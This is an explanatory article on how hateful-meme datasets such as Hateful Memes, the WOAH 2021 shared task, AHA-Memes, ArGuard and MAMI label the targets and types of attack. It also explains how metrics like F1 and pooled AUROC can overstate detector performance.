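# Target and Attack-Type Labels in Hateful Meme Datasets

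## Hateful memes and the yes-or-no label

An internet meme is a picture with a short text over it that people copy, alter and share on social media. Most memes are jokes, but hateful memes use the same format to attack people on the basis of a protected characteristic such as race, religion, sex or disability. Platforms have too many posts for staff to check them all, so they rely on software to find hateful memes, and researchers build labeled datasets to train and test this software. The most widely used dataset, from 2020, labels each meme only as hateful or not hateful. Many later datasets also label whom a meme attacks and how.

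Memes are hard for software to classify because their meaning often depends on the text and image together. For example, the caption "You always know how to make an entrance" is a compliment on its own, but it makes fun of someone's driving when paired with a photograph of a car that has crashed halfway through a garage door. A program that scores the caption and the photograph separately, then combines the two scores, finds nothing mean in either. Facebook AI's *Hateful Memes Challenge and dataset for research on harmful multimodal content* (2020), which announced the dataset, calls this design late fusion. It is easier to build than early fusion, in which the program combines text and image before classifying them, but it works badly on memes like this one.

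### The Hateful Memes Challenge

Facebook AI released the dataset of 10,000 memes with a competition that offered $100,000 in prizes. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) defines hate as any direct or indirect attack on people because of their race, ethnicity, caste, nationality, immigration status, religion, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability or disease. An attack here means violent or dehumanizing speech (such as comparing people to animals), a statement that some people are inferior, or a call to exclude or segregate them. Mocking hate crimes also counts as hate.

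The definition excludes two kinds of attack. The first is an attack on an individual, famous or not, that does not rest on a protected characteristic. For example, a meme that calls a senator a crook is not hate, but one that sneers at her religion is. The second is an attack on a group that perpetrates hate, such as a terrorist organization, although a meme that equates the organization with everyone of some ethnicity still counts as hate. Annotators therefore need to know who is in the picture and what that person or group stands for, and outsiders often lack that knowledge when the content is coded.

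Kiela and colleagues chose a single label to settle whether a post comes down or stays up, the two possible outcomes under Facebook's published rules. Earlier work on text had sorted posts into hateful, offensive and normal, but they objected that the line between hateful and offensive is murky and gives a moderator less to act on. Although the definition mirrors Facebook's rules, the annotators did not work for Facebook or apply its hate speech policy, and the labels do not reflect the company's official position, according to Facebook AI's *The Hateful Memes Challenge README*, the notes that accompany the data.

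The memes in the dataset are also reconstructions of the ones people originally posted. Kiela and colleagues began with more than a million images from public Facebook groups in the United States. Removing duplicates and images that were not memes left 162,000. Annotators then removed memes that were not in English, memes with content such as nudity or calls to violence, and memes with slurs, on the ground that a slur is hateful without a picture. About 46,000 remained. To avoid copyright problems, the annotators rebuilt these by searching Getty Images' stock library for a picture that preserved the original meaning and placing the original text over it. They dropped any meme for which they found no suitable picture, which presumably excluded, for example, memes that depend on one recognizable cartoon character.

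Three annotators, each with four hours of training, then rated every rebuilt meme as definitely hateful, not sure or definitely not hateful, so the yes-or-no label began as a three-point scale. Where the annotators disagreed sharply, hate speech specialists decided, and if the specialists also disagreed, the meme was left out of the dataset. Even so, agreement between the annotators was only moderate.

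For each hateful meme, the annotators also tried to make harmless versions, which Kiela and colleagues call benign confounders. Each one changes either the picture or the text, as little as possible, so that the meme is no longer hateful. In the garage example, replacing the car with a bride on a staircase makes the caption a compliment again, and keeping the car but changing the caption to "The repairs will take two weeks" leaves a meme that mocks nobody. A program that uses only text must give the same answer for the hateful meme and the version with a new picture, because their captions are identical, so it gets one of them wrong. A program that uses only pictures has the same problem with the version whose text has changed.

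Half of the test memes are hateful, so random guessing would score 50%. In 40% of the test set, the hatefulness depends on image and text together, and in 10% the image or the text is hateful by itself. Another 40% are confounders, half with a new image and half with a new text, and the last 10% are unrelated harmless memes. In results from May 2020, a text-only model classified 59.20% of the memes correctly and image-only models about 52%. The best model, a version of Visual BERT pretrained on captioned photographs, reached 64.73%, and human annotators reached 84.7%.

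Models have since scored higher. *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported 82.1%, less than three points below the human figure. *Beyond Hate* (Herrmann, Eder and colleagues, 2026) measured 80% for GPT-5.1 on memes from the same dataset, without training it on the task.

It is less clear how well such a score predicts performance on real platforms. *Memes in the Wild* (2021) found that ordinary memes, unlike the rebuilt ones, need software to extract their captions from the image, which introduces errors. They also come in more formats, including screenshots of conversations and text on a plain background. Facebook AI also acknowledges that some of the training labels are wrong.

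### What one label leaves out

Another hypothetical meme shows a man in a wheelchair at the foot of a staircase, with a caption that makes a joke of it. Yet another shows worshippers outside a mosque, with a caption demanding that all of them leave the country. Both are hateful, so the dataset would record each as a line of text, an image file and the number 1. Neither record would show that one meme mocks disabled people while the other calls for the exclusion of Muslims.

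A moderator who has to explain a removal would like to know whom the meme attacks and how, as would anyone assessing what a detector is good at. Suppose a test set holds 50 jokes about wheelchair users and 50 demands to expel Muslims. A detector that catches every joke but none of the demands finds half of the hateful memes, and so does one that catches 25 of each. With only the yes-or-no label, nobody can tell that the first detector misses every attack on Muslims.

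Kiela and colleagues broke down the hateful memes in their development set (a small set used to tune models before the final test) by protected category and type of attack. The breakdown is in the supplement to the conference version of their paper. Race or ethnicity came up in 47.1% of the memes, religion in 39.3%, gender in 14.8% and disability or disease in 8.2%. One meme can attack several categories, so the percentages for all nine add up to about 135. They assigned each meme only one type of attack. Comparison with criminals was the most common at 17.2%, ahead of negative stereotypes (15.6%) and mockery of hate crimes (14.0%). Comparison with animals and calls for exclusion each accounted for 4.0%. Slurs accounted for 2.0%, despite the earlier step meant to remove them.

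These shares are based on few memes. The development set has about 500, half of them hateful, so 4.0% is about ten memes. Kiela and colleagues also say that their lists of categories and attacks are incomplete. The released files have no field for category or attack type. *Findings of the WOAH 5 Shared Task* (Mathias, Nie and colleagues, 2021) added both kinds of label a year later.

The binary label also captures some kinds of intolerance much better than others. Herrmann and colleagues had three annotators relabel 2,030 of the memes, marking incivility (a rude or dismissive tone) separately from intolerance (content that attacks pluralism or disqualifies whole groups). The original label matched the new intolerance label on 89% of the memes. More than 90% of the memes marked as racist, religiously intolerant or intolerant about gender already carried the label "hateful", compared with 35%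 of those marked as politically intolerant, a category that covers memes that delegitimize opposing views or call for the elimination of political actors.

Politically intolerant memes are labeled hateful at the same rate as memes in the whole sample, so knowing that a meme is politically intolerant gives no clue to its original label. The count is small (63 memes), but the result is expected, since the definition of hate does not include political opinion as a protected characteristic. A score on Hateful Memes measures how well a model detects attacks on identity, but a reader who sees only "hateful" and "not hateful" could easily assume it measures more than that.

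### How researchers score a detector

Accuracy, the share of memes that a detector labels correctly, can make a poor detector look good. Herrmann and colleagues used the binary label to train LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, a vision-language model, which takes an image and text together and answers in text. The model reached 73% accuracy and wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless memes, but it missed 75% of the hateful ones. About 35% of the sample was hateful, so a program that always answered "not hateful" would have been about 65% accurate.

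Precision and recall pull these errors apart. Scale LLaVA's error rates to 2,000 memes, 700 of them hateful. The model flags 188 memes, of which 175 are hateful and 13 are not. Precision is the share of flagged memes that really are hateful: 175/188, or 0.93. Recall is the share of hateful memes that the model flags: 175/700, or 0.25. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.93 \times 0.25}{0.93 + 0.25} \approx 0.39$$

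The harmonic mean stays near the lower of its two inputs, so excellent precision does not rescue a detector with poor recall.

The same calculation for the "not hateful" class gives an F1 of 0.83. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two classes' scores, here 0.61. Weighted F1 weights each class by its share of the memes, which gives 0.35 × 0.39 + 0.65 × 0.83 ≈ 0.68. (Herrmann and colleagues report 0.67, and rounding accounts for the difference.) Weighted F1 is higher because most of the memes are not hateful and the model does well on those.

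With finer labels the choice of average matters more. Many of these schemes are multi-label: one meme may carry several labels at once, and the detector makes a separate yes-or-no decision on each. A meme about Muslim women might carry both "religion" and "sex". Here is an invented detector, run on 100 memes with one common label and one rare one:

| Label | Memes with the label | Found | Missed | False alarms | F1 |
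|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 80 | 72 | 8 | 8 | 0.90 |
| Disability | 10 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.17 |

Macro-F1 is 0.53 and weighted F1 is 0.82. Micro-F1, which is computed from all the decisions pooled together, is 0.85, based on 73 attacks found, 17 missed and 9 false alarms. The detector misses nine out of ten attacks on disabled people, but a reader who saw only the micro-F1 would think it was a good detector.

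Papers differ in which F1 average they use as their main measure. *AHA-Memes* (2026), which presents a dataset of Arabic memes with both binary and finer labels, uses macro-F1 for the binary task. *ExPO-HM* (Mei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also uses macro-F1 for the binary task, but uses micro-F1 for the finer labels because some categories are much more common than others. This is a common reason for choosing micro-F1, but rare categories then barely affect the score. A macro-F1 score from one paper can't be compared with a micro-F1 score from another.

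All of these measures use the detector's yes-or-no answers. Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a meme counts as hateful. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on that threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful meme scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two hateful memes score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six possible pairs of one hateful and one harmless meme, the hateful meme scores higher in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

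Kiela and colleagues recommend AUROC as the main metric for their dataset, with accuracy as a second. Many papers multiply AUROC by 100, and on that scale the best model of 2020 scored 71.41. A model with a good AUROC ranks memes well, but it can still miss most of the hateful ones if its decision threshold is too high.

### Detection or measurement

Finer labels cost money because someone has to write the categories, train annotators to use them and settle disagreements. This expense might bring two quite different benefits.

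Labels that record the target and type of attack might make a detector more accurate, as Mei and colleagues argue in the *ExPO-HM* paper. Human annotators learn from a manual that sets out the kinds of violation rather than from examples marked yes or no, and a model might benefit from the same structure. Alternatively, finer labels may leave detection unchanged and only show researchers which groups and forms of attack the detector misses. Labels that improve detection have to cover the training data, which runs to thousands of memes, while labels that only improve measurement are needed just for the test set.

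The question is most pressing for coded extremism, which is extremist content expressed in symbols, numbers, characters or euphemisms that insiders recognize and outsiders may not. Neo-Nazis, for example, have long written 88 for "Heil Hitler" because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet. A meme with 88 in a corner may contain no slur, insult or visible victim. Would a label for the target and form of attack help a model detect such a meme, or only let researchers count how often the model fails?

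## Protected category and attack type labels, from WOAH 2021 to 2026

In 2021, Mathias and colleagues, including Douwe Kiela, first author on the original paper, added their finer labels to the Hateful Memes dataset and used them in a shared task at the Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms (WOAH). Research teams trained systems on the same memes, and the organizers scored the systems on test memes whose labels the teams had not seen. The best AUROC scores were above 0.9, but they overstate how well the systems could name the target of a hateful meme, largely because of how the organizers calculated them.

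### How moderators relabeled the memes

The organizers had trained professional moderators annotate only the memes already labeled "hateful". Three moderators looked at each meme and marked whom it attacks (the protected category) and how (the attack type). They could tick more than one option on either list, or "not sure" if they saw no clear group or no clear attack. A majority vote decided the final labels. The meme in the earlier example shows worshippers outside a mosque, with a caption demanding that they leave the country. If all three moderators tick religion, two tick exclusion and one ticks contempt, the meme is labeled religion and exclusion.

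Memes that the 2020 annotators had labeled "not hateful" automatically received an "empty" label for both protected category and attack type. Moderators did not review these memes, so they could not correct any hateful ones the annotators had missed, which could easily happen with coded memes. Because "empty" means the same as "not hateful", a system in this competition had to decide whether a meme was hateful as well as identify its category and attack type.

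A few hateful memes also have an empty label. *Racist or Sexist Meme?* (Bin Zia, Castro and Tyson, 2021) reports 5,493 harmless memes in the training set, but 5,495 memes with an empty category and 5,532 with an empty attack type. So 2 hateful memes have no category and 39 have no attack type, probably because the moderators disagreed or were unsure. The moderators agreed more often on the category than on the attack type.

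These are the five categories, with definitions shortened from Mathias and colleagues:

| Protected category | Definition | Training memes | Test memes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | A group with a shared belief system | 1,078 | 166 |
| Race | A group with similar racialized physical characteristics | 1,008 | 169 |
| Sex | A group with particular physical sexual attributes or sexual identifications | 746 | 82 |
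| Nationality | A group from a particular country or region | 325 | 42 |
| Disability | A group with conditions that generally lead to permanent dependence on people, treatment or equipment | 255 | 63 |

And these are the seven attack types:

| Attack type | Definition | Training memes | Test memes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dehumanizing | Presenting a group as subhuman, explicitly or implicitly | 1,318 | 209 |
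| Inferiority | Claiming that a group is worth less than another group or than society in general | 658 | 102 |
| Inciting violence | Calling for harm to a group, explicitly or implicitly | 407 | 68 |
| Mocking | Joking about, belittling or disparaging a group | 378 | 84 |
| Contempt | Expressing intensely negative feelings about a group | 235 | 21 |
| Slurs | Using prejudicial terms for a group | 205 | 10 |
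| Exclusion | Advocating, planning or justifying a group's exclusion or segregation | 114 | 12 |

The training set has 3,007 hateful memes and the test set has 480. Most have one protected category and one attack type, although the scheme allows several. Dehumanizing applies to 44% of the hateful training memes and exclusion to less than 4%. The test set has only 10 slur memes, so finding one more raises a system's recall for slurs by ten percentage points, and scores for the rare labels therefore mean little.

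The five categories are also fewer than the eleven characteristics in the dataset's definition of hate. Mathias and colleagues give immigrants as an example of a group a meme might attack, but they have no category for immigration status, so a moderator would presumably choose nationality. Attacks on gay people would have to go under sex, and caste has no obvious category.

Small changes in the category definitions seem to affect the labels a lot. In 2020, Kiela and colleagues reported that 47% of the hateful memes in the development set targeted race or ethnicity, 39% religion and 15% gender. On what appears to be the same set, the moderators marked race on 32%, religion on 39% and sex on 23%. Dropping ethnicity from the category name may account for some of the fall in race.

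### The systems and their scores

Three teams described systems for the competition. Aggarwal, Liman and colleagues (2021), from the University of Duisburg-Essen, had the best score on protected category and did not enter the attack type task. Their paper, *VL-BERT+*, describes a system built on the winner of the original Hateful Memes Challenge, which uses VL-BERT, a model that processes words and regions of the image together. They erased the caption from each picture and filled in the gap, so that the letters would not distort the image features. They then used other software to tag each face with an apparent race, gender and emotion, and added the keywords that Google's web search associates with the picture. A keyword can name a person or place, and many memes make no sense without that name.

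The team came up with the emotion tags itself, and they raised the test score only from 0.912 to 0.914. The team also made extra training memes by distorting pictures and rewording captions, but these hardly helped.

Bin Zia and colleagues, of Queen Mary University of London, got the best score on attack type with a much simpler design. They used CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions, to convert each picture into a list of numbers. They did the same for the caption with CLIP and two multilingual text models, LASER and LaBSE. They then joined the lists and trained logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, to predict the labels.

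In *Multimodal or Text?*, Kougia and Pavlopoulos (2021) of Stockholm University describe two entries. The first, a version of the standard text model BERT, uses only the text, yet it beat the organizers' baseline, VisualBERT, which also uses the picture, on both tasks. The second averaged the text-only BERT with a version that also had image features.

| System | Uses image | Category | Attack type |
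|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "empty" | No | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| VisualBERT baseline | Yes | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Kougia and Pavlopoulos, text-only BERT | No | 0.876 | 0.881 |
| Kougia and Pavlopoulos, averaged models | Yes | 0.865 | 0.890 |
| Bin Zia and colleagues | Yes | 0.901 | 0.913 |
| Aggarwal and colleagues, without emotion tags | Yes | 0.912 | not entered |
| Aggarwal and colleagues, with emotion tags | Yes | 0.914 | not entered |

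The success of a text-only system is odd, because Kiela and colleagues built the dataset to defeat such systems. Mathias and colleagues suggest that BERT may have picked up unintended biases in a fairly small dataset. They also write that BERT outperformed the same team's multimodal system, but this is true only for protected category. On attack type, the multimodal system, which averaged two models, scored 0.890 against BERT's 0.881. The higher score doesn't show that the images helped, as Kougia and Pavlopoulos point out, because averaging two models often raises the score whatever their inputs.

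Mathias and colleagues go further and suggest, with the Queen Mary system in mind, that a better text encoding might be enough to do well on this dataset. But in the Queen Mary team's own comparison on its development memes, a classifier that used only CLIP's image features scored 0.93 on category and 0.94 on attack type, while the best text-only classifier scored 0.89 and 0.92.

Some attack types do depend on vocabulary. On a development set that Kougia and Pavlopoulos held back from the labeled memes, text-only BERT reached an F1 of 0.83 for slurs, although the training data has few examples. Its F1 was zero for contempt, exclusion and inciting violence, even though inciting violence has about twice as many training examples as slurs. This makes sense if the model mostly learns words, because slurs are specific words, while people can call for violence or exclusion in many ways.

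### What the official score measures

With a single yes-or-no label, AUROC compares hateful memes with harmless ones. The category task has six labels (five categories and "empty"), which can be combined in two ways. The first computes an AUROC for each label and averages the results. The second pools all meme-label pairs and measures how often a correct pair outranks an incorrect one, even if the two pairs have different memes and different labels.

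Kougia and Pavlopoulos write that the official evaluation script pools the labels before computing AUROC, and Aggarwal and colleagues describe the measure the same way. Mathias and colleagues only call it the standard AUROC for multi-label classification, but the score of their simplest baseline, which always answers "empty", confirms the pooling. This baseline gives every meme the same score on any one label, so the average of the per-label AUROCs would be exactly 0.5, but the published figure is 0.70.

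The label counts reproduce that figure. The 1,000 test memes and six labels make 6,000 pairings. Of these, 1,042 are correct: 520 harmless memes with "empty", and 522 category labels spread over the 480 hateful memes. The other 4,958 are incorrect. The baseline gives its top score to "empty" on all 1,000 memes, which covers 520 correct pairings and 480 incorrect ones, and it gives zero to everything else. The AUROC is then

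$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{520}{1042} - \frac{480}{4958}\right) \approx 0.70$$

For attack type, with eight labels, the same calculation is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{520}{1026} - \frac{480}{6974}\right) \approx 0.72$$

which also matches the published score.

The same counts give the scores of some imaginary detectors. None of the workshop papers reports these figures, which are arithmetic on the published counts:

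| Imaginary detector | Category | Attack type |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the meme and ranks the labels by how common they are in training | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Separates hateful from harmless perfectly, then picks among the finer labels at random | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Separates hateful from harmless perfectly, then ranks the finer labels by how common they are in training | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The last of these detectors would have won both tasks. It labels every harmless meme "empty" and ranks the categories for every hateful meme in the same order: religion, race, sex, nationality, disability. Even for a joke about a wheelchair user, it ranks religion first and disability last. It still scores 0.94 because most of the comparisons behind the score don't depend on the choice of category. Only about 19% compare a correct category with an incorrect one, both on hateful memes. The rest involve an "empty"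 label or a harmless meme, and a detector can get all of those right just by identifying which memes are hateful.

This calculation assumes that every hateful test meme has at least one protected category and one attack type. A few hateful memes in the training set do not, but such exceptions are so rare that they would barely change the figures.

Real systems do not separate hateful from harmless memes perfectly, so they must reach 0.91 in some other way. Aggarwal and colleagues report an AUROC for each label on the 640 memes of the development data. The "empty" row measures how well a system separates harmless memes from hateful ones:

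| Label | VisualBERT baseline | VL-BERT with web keywords | VL-BERT with all tags (winner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Race | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Sex | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Disability | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Nationality | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Empty | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Pooled score | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The system with web keywords has a much higher pooled score than VisualBERT but is worse at telling hateful memes from harmless ones (0.71 against 0.78). The winner is about as good as VisualBERT at this, with a score of 0.79, and almost all of its advantage over VisualBERT comes from naming the group.

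A system with a pooled score of 0.91 can therefore be perfect at detecting hate but very bad at naming the target, or mediocre at detecting hate and fairly good at naming the target. A moderator would use these two systems very differently.

The winner's yes-or-no decisions on the same memes were much worse than its score of 0.92. It called 138 of the 246 hateful memes harmless. It found 52 of 95 attacks on religion, 22 of 78 on race, 19 of 56 on sex, 9 of 22 on disability and 4 of 26 on nationality. Aggarwal and colleagues blame the errors on a shortage of examples for most labels. They tried training on fewer harmless memes to balance the data, but the system got worse at recognizing harmless memes.

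Pooled scores also make Kougia and Pavlopoulos's system look better than its per-label scores do. Their text-only BERT had a pooled AUROC of 0.931 on protected category, higher than its AUROC on any of the six individual labels (0.776 to 0.913). This is possible because pooling also gives credit for scoring common labels higher than rare ones. On attack type, the same system had a pooled AUROC of 0.929, but its F1 scores on the eight labels average only 0.36.

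### Why one team reported both 0.96 and 0.90

The abstract of Bin Zia and colleagues' paper gives scores of 0.96 for category and 0.97 for attack type. These are for a development set of 540 memes whose labels the team had. The official scores of 0.901 and 0.913, which the paper also gives in a footnote, are for the hidden test set.

The development set was easier for at least two reasons. One is that it overlaps with another development set, of 500 memes, that the team had used to tune its classifier. The training set and the two development sets add up to 9,540 memes, but Kougia and Pavlopoulos count only 9,140 different ones. All 400 duplicates are memes that appear in both development sets, so the team had tuned its classifier on about three quarters of the memes in its headline result.

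The balance of labels also raised the development score. Harmless memes make up 63% of the development set and 52% of the test set, and the pooled score depends less on choosing the right category when more memes are harmless. A hypothetical detector that separates hateful from harmless memes perfectly but picks the category at random would score 0.94 on the development set and 0.91 on the test set. This difference is about half of the drop from 0.96 to 0.90.

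### What the 2021 task left untested

Each task's single score combines detecting whether a meme is hateful with naming its target or attack type. The competition could easily have measured these separately, for example by also scoring the category labels on hateful memes alone.

It also did not test whether finer labels help a system detect hate. According to Mathias and colleagues, no team used the connection between the two kinds of label; each trained one model for category and, if it entered both tasks, another for attack type.

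Kougia and Pavlopoulos came closest to testing this, in a comparison they did not highlight. They trained text-only BERT separately on the yes-or-no labels, the categories and the attack types, and scored all three versions on the same development memes. The version trained on yes-or-no labels distinguished hateful memes from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.821, compared with 0.776 for the version trained on categories and 0.778 for the version trained on attack types.

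Finer labels made detection worse here, but the comparison is not entirely fair. The models trained on finer labels did not produce a score for "empty", so Kougia and Pavlopoulos calculated one by subtracting the highest category or attack score from 1. As a result, a meme with moderate scores for three groups got the same "empty" score as a meme with a moderate score for only one. A model trained to predict both "empty" and the finer labels might do better.

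### The same attack types in Arabic

Researchers have since labeled parts of Hateful Memes in other ways. Herrmann and colleagues, for example, labeled tone and content. In July 2026, *AHA-Memes*, a dataset of 5,000 Arabic memes, used the seven attack types again and defined them in almost the same words as the 2021 task.

The memes come from public pages on Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and Twitter (now X), mostly pages about public figures, politics and social commentary. Unlike the English memes, they are the originals. The researchers removed near-duplicates, extracted the captions with software, and dropped any meme in which the software found no text. Three native speakers from an outside company labeled the memes, using guidelines in Arabic and English that cover dialects and local references. The work cost about $4,000, or 80 cents a meme, so a research group could afford to label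 a full training set this way.

An annotator first decides whether a meme is hateful. If it is, the annotator picks one or more of the seven attack types, or "other" if none fits. If it is not, the annotator picks from humor, sarcasm and "other". These labels for harmless memes are the main change from the 2021 scheme, which gives all harmless memes the same empty label. A detector is much more likely to mistake a harmless sarcastic joke for hate than a harmless picture of a cat, and the extra labels make it possible to check how often it does.

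The memes contain a very different mixture of attacks from the English ones:

| Attack type | Share of hateful memes, WOAH 2021 (training set) | Share of hateful memes, AHA-Memes | Number in AHA-Memes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mocking | 13% | 54% | 1,007 |
| Inciting violence | 14% | 25% | 456 |
| Dehumanizing | 44% | 19% | 347 |
| Slurs | 7% | 18% | 341 |
| Contempt | 8% | 9% | 175 |
| Inferiority | 22% | 6% | 103 |
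| Exclusion | 4% | 1% | 17 |

Slurs and incitement rose partly because Hateful Memes was filtered for slurs and calls to violence, while AHA-Memes was not. The reason mocking and dehumanizing changed places is less clear. Arabic memes on these pages may mock more. Annotators may also have distinguished the two labels differently, since a picture of a group as animals is usually both a joke and a claim that its members are subhuman. AHA-Memes has 145 memes labeled both mocking and dehumanizing, more than for any other pair of labels.

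*AHA-Memes* reports results for text models, image models, combinations of the two, and vision-language models. The best on the yes-or-no task was Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, after training on 3,500 of the memes. It had a macro-F1 of 0.768 and found 66% of the hateful memes. Without that training, its macro-F1 was 0.643 and it found 32%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, also without training on the memes, scored 0.711 and 0.628. The models tested were not the newest at the time (the researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro to produce additional labels), so the scores are not an upper limit on what models can do.

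The untrained models and the annotators also received different instructions. The models' prompt listed political and social groups among the groups a hateful meme might attack, but the annotators' guidelines did not. An untrained model could therefore be marked wrong for following its prompt. This can't explain why the untrained models missed so much hate, because a wider definition should make them flag more memes.

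On the finer labels, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best macro-F1, at 0.340, or 0.358 when the prompt asked it to explain its reasoning in English first. Qwen3-VL-8B reached 0.334 after training. These scores are far below the 0.91 from the 2021 competition, but most of the difference could come from the choice of measure. Text-only BERT had a pooled AUROC of 0.929 on the English attack types but a macro-F1 of 0.36.

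The 0.340 also covers more than attack types, since it averages scores for ten labels that include humor, sarcasm and "other", which can apply to any meme. Each label has equal weight, so the 3 test memes labeled exclusion affect the average as much as the 333 labeled sarcasm, and models almost never got exclusion right.

Some of the low scores come from models that apply a label too often. Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled 264 test memes as contempt, while annotators gave that label to 50. Even if those 264 included all 50, the model's F1 for contempt could be no higher than 0.32. A smaller Gemini model labeled 885 of the 1,000 test memes as humorous, while annotators labeled 332 that way. Favoring common labels gave the smaller model the highest micro-F1 of any model (0.486) but a macro-F1 of only 0.271.

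### The ArGuard competition

Two months later, a competition used the same memes. *ARGUARD SHARED TASK* (Alam, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's two tracks, one on memes and one on harmful requests to chatbots. Across both tracks, 35 teams took part in the final round. The meme track had a yes-or-no task, which received 16 submissions, and a task with the ten finer labels, which received 11. The organizers ranked submissions to both tasks by macro-F1, which avoids the problem with pooled scores in 2021. Teams could train on 4,500 labeled memes, and the organizers hid the labels of the remaining 500 for the test.

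| Task | Best score | Second | Organizers' baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful or not | 0.823 | 0.790 | 0.678 |
| Ten finer labels | 0.419 | 0.390 | 0.295 |

The team iMak AI Lab, which won the yes-or-no task, combined 18 versions of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL with 4 Arabic text models. It averaged the probabilities within each group, then gave the vision-language models a weight of 0.85 and the text models 0.15. Ahmed Younis, who won the finer task, averaged eight copies of a Qwen3-VL model already trained on memes. He also set a separate decision threshold for each label, which helps with rare labels because a model trained on ten examples of exclusion will seldom give a new one a probability above 50%.

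These scores are better than the 0.768 and 0.340 in *AHA-Memes*, but only loosely comparable with them. The 500 hidden memes are half of the 1,000 on which *AHA-Memes* tested its models, and the teams could train on the other half. The hidden half also has a smaller share of hateful memes (30%, compared with 38% of the memes available for training) and more humor.

The baseline scores are also doubtful. The baseline model, the Arabic text model AraBERTv2, has the same scores in the competition as in *AHA-Memes*, to three decimal places, on all four measures that both papers report. A model is unlikely to get identical scores on 500 memes and on 1,000, so the organizers probably copied the figures from the larger test. If so, we don't know exactly how far the teams beat the baseline.

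Text alone again did surprisingly well. A team that used only an Arabic text model came sixth of 16 on the yes-or-no task with 0.770, ahead of many that added image features, and two teams found that adding image features lowered their scores. Alam and colleagues conclude that most of the signal is in the caption. But the top three systems all used vision-language models trained on image and text, and the winner's vision-language models scored eight points higher than its text models. So the picture does seem to help if a single model processes it together with the caption.

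Both winners also trained on the two kinds of label at once, which no team had done in 2021. Younis's model learned to give the yes-or-no answer and the ten finer labels together, and iMak AI Lab's text models learned the finer labels as a side task. Alam and colleagues give no scores for the same systems without the finer labels, so it is unclear whether these labels made either system better at finding hate. Younis's system came only third on the yes-or-no task, and iMak AI Lab's text models made up just 15% of the winning combination.

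Most of the remaining mistakes are confusions between hateful mocking and harmless sarcasm or humor. According to Alam and colleagues, the difference depends on whom the joke targets. A model might learn this difference more easily from memes labeled with their target, but in AHA-Memes those labels come from Gemini 3.1 Pro, not from the annotators.

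## Types of misogyny in the MAMI dataset

In *SemEval-2022 Task 5*, Fersini, Gasparini and colleagues (2022) describe the dataset they built for a competition called Multimedia Automatic Misogyny Identification (MAMI). All its hateful memes attack women, so it needs no label for the target. The finer labels record only the form of the attack: shaming, stereotype, objectification or violence.

The best scores in the competition were 0.834 on the binary task of deciding whether a meme is misogynous and 0.731 on the task of identifying the type of misogyny. The type score is a poor measure of how well a system distinguishes the types, because a system can get most of that score just by detecting misogynous memes.

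### Collecting and labeling the memes

Fersini and colleagues collected memes from Twitter, Reddit and sites for making and sharing memes, such as 9GAG, Know Your Meme and Imgur. To find enough misogynous ones, they looked through threads of memes about women and threads by people who identify as anti-women or anti-feminist, such as followers of MGTOW ("Men Going Their Own Way"). They also followed discussions of famous women such as Michelle Obama and searched hashtags such as #girlfriend and #feminist.

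Many of the harmless memes are also about women, so a program can't identify misogyny just by detecting a woman in the picture. These memes are somewhat like the benign confounders in Hateful Memes, except that people actually posted them.

Crowdworkers labeled 15,000 memes, with three people on each meme. They decided whether the meme was misogynous and, if so, ticked one or more types. A majority vote settled the labels. The released dataset has 10,000 training memes and 1,000 test memes, and half of each set is misogynous. These are the four types, with definitions shortened from the annotators' guidelines:

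| Type | Definition | Training memes | Test memes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaming | Insulting women because of some characteristic of the body | 1,274 | 146 |
| Stereotype | Presenting a fixed idea of women's role in society, their personality and domestic behavior, or feminism | 2,810 | 350 |
| Objectification | Treating a woman as an object, usually by dwelling on her physical appeal | 2,202 | 348 |
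| Violence | Showing physical or verbal violence against women, or alluding to an intent to use force | 953 | 153 |

The annotation guidelines define shaming more narrowly than the main text of the paper, which also includes insults to a woman's personality and "slut shaming". An annotator following the guidelines would have had no obvious label for a meme that insults a woman for her sex life.

Misogyny in MAMI is a broader category than hate in Hateful Memes. The guidelines include any offensive, sexist or hateful scene that targets women, even if it is weak or implicit, so an ordinary joke about women belonging in the kitchen qualifies. Annotators rated how misogynous each misogynous meme was from one to three stars, but the competition files don't include these ratings.

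One training meme has the caption "SANDWICH!!!!!! don't make me tell you twice woman." Its labels are stereotype, objectification and violence. The demand for a sandwich relies on the idea that women belong in the kitchen, and the rest of the caption is a threat. The reason for the objectification label is less obvious, but the annotators may have thought the meme treats the woman as an appliance. If each meme could have only one label, they would have had to choose between the stereotype and the threat.

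### The test memes have more labels

Although half of the memes are misogynous in both sets, the types are much more common in the test set. Muti, Korre and Barrón-Cedeño (2022), in *UniBO at SemEval-2022 Task 5*, counted the memes with each combination of types, and the last two rows of this table come from their counts:

| Share of misogynous memes with | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
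| Shaming | 25% | 29% |
| Stereotype | 56% | 70% |
| Objectification | 44% | 70% |
| Violence | 19% | 31% |
| More than one type | 37% | 78% |
| No type | 5% | 0% |

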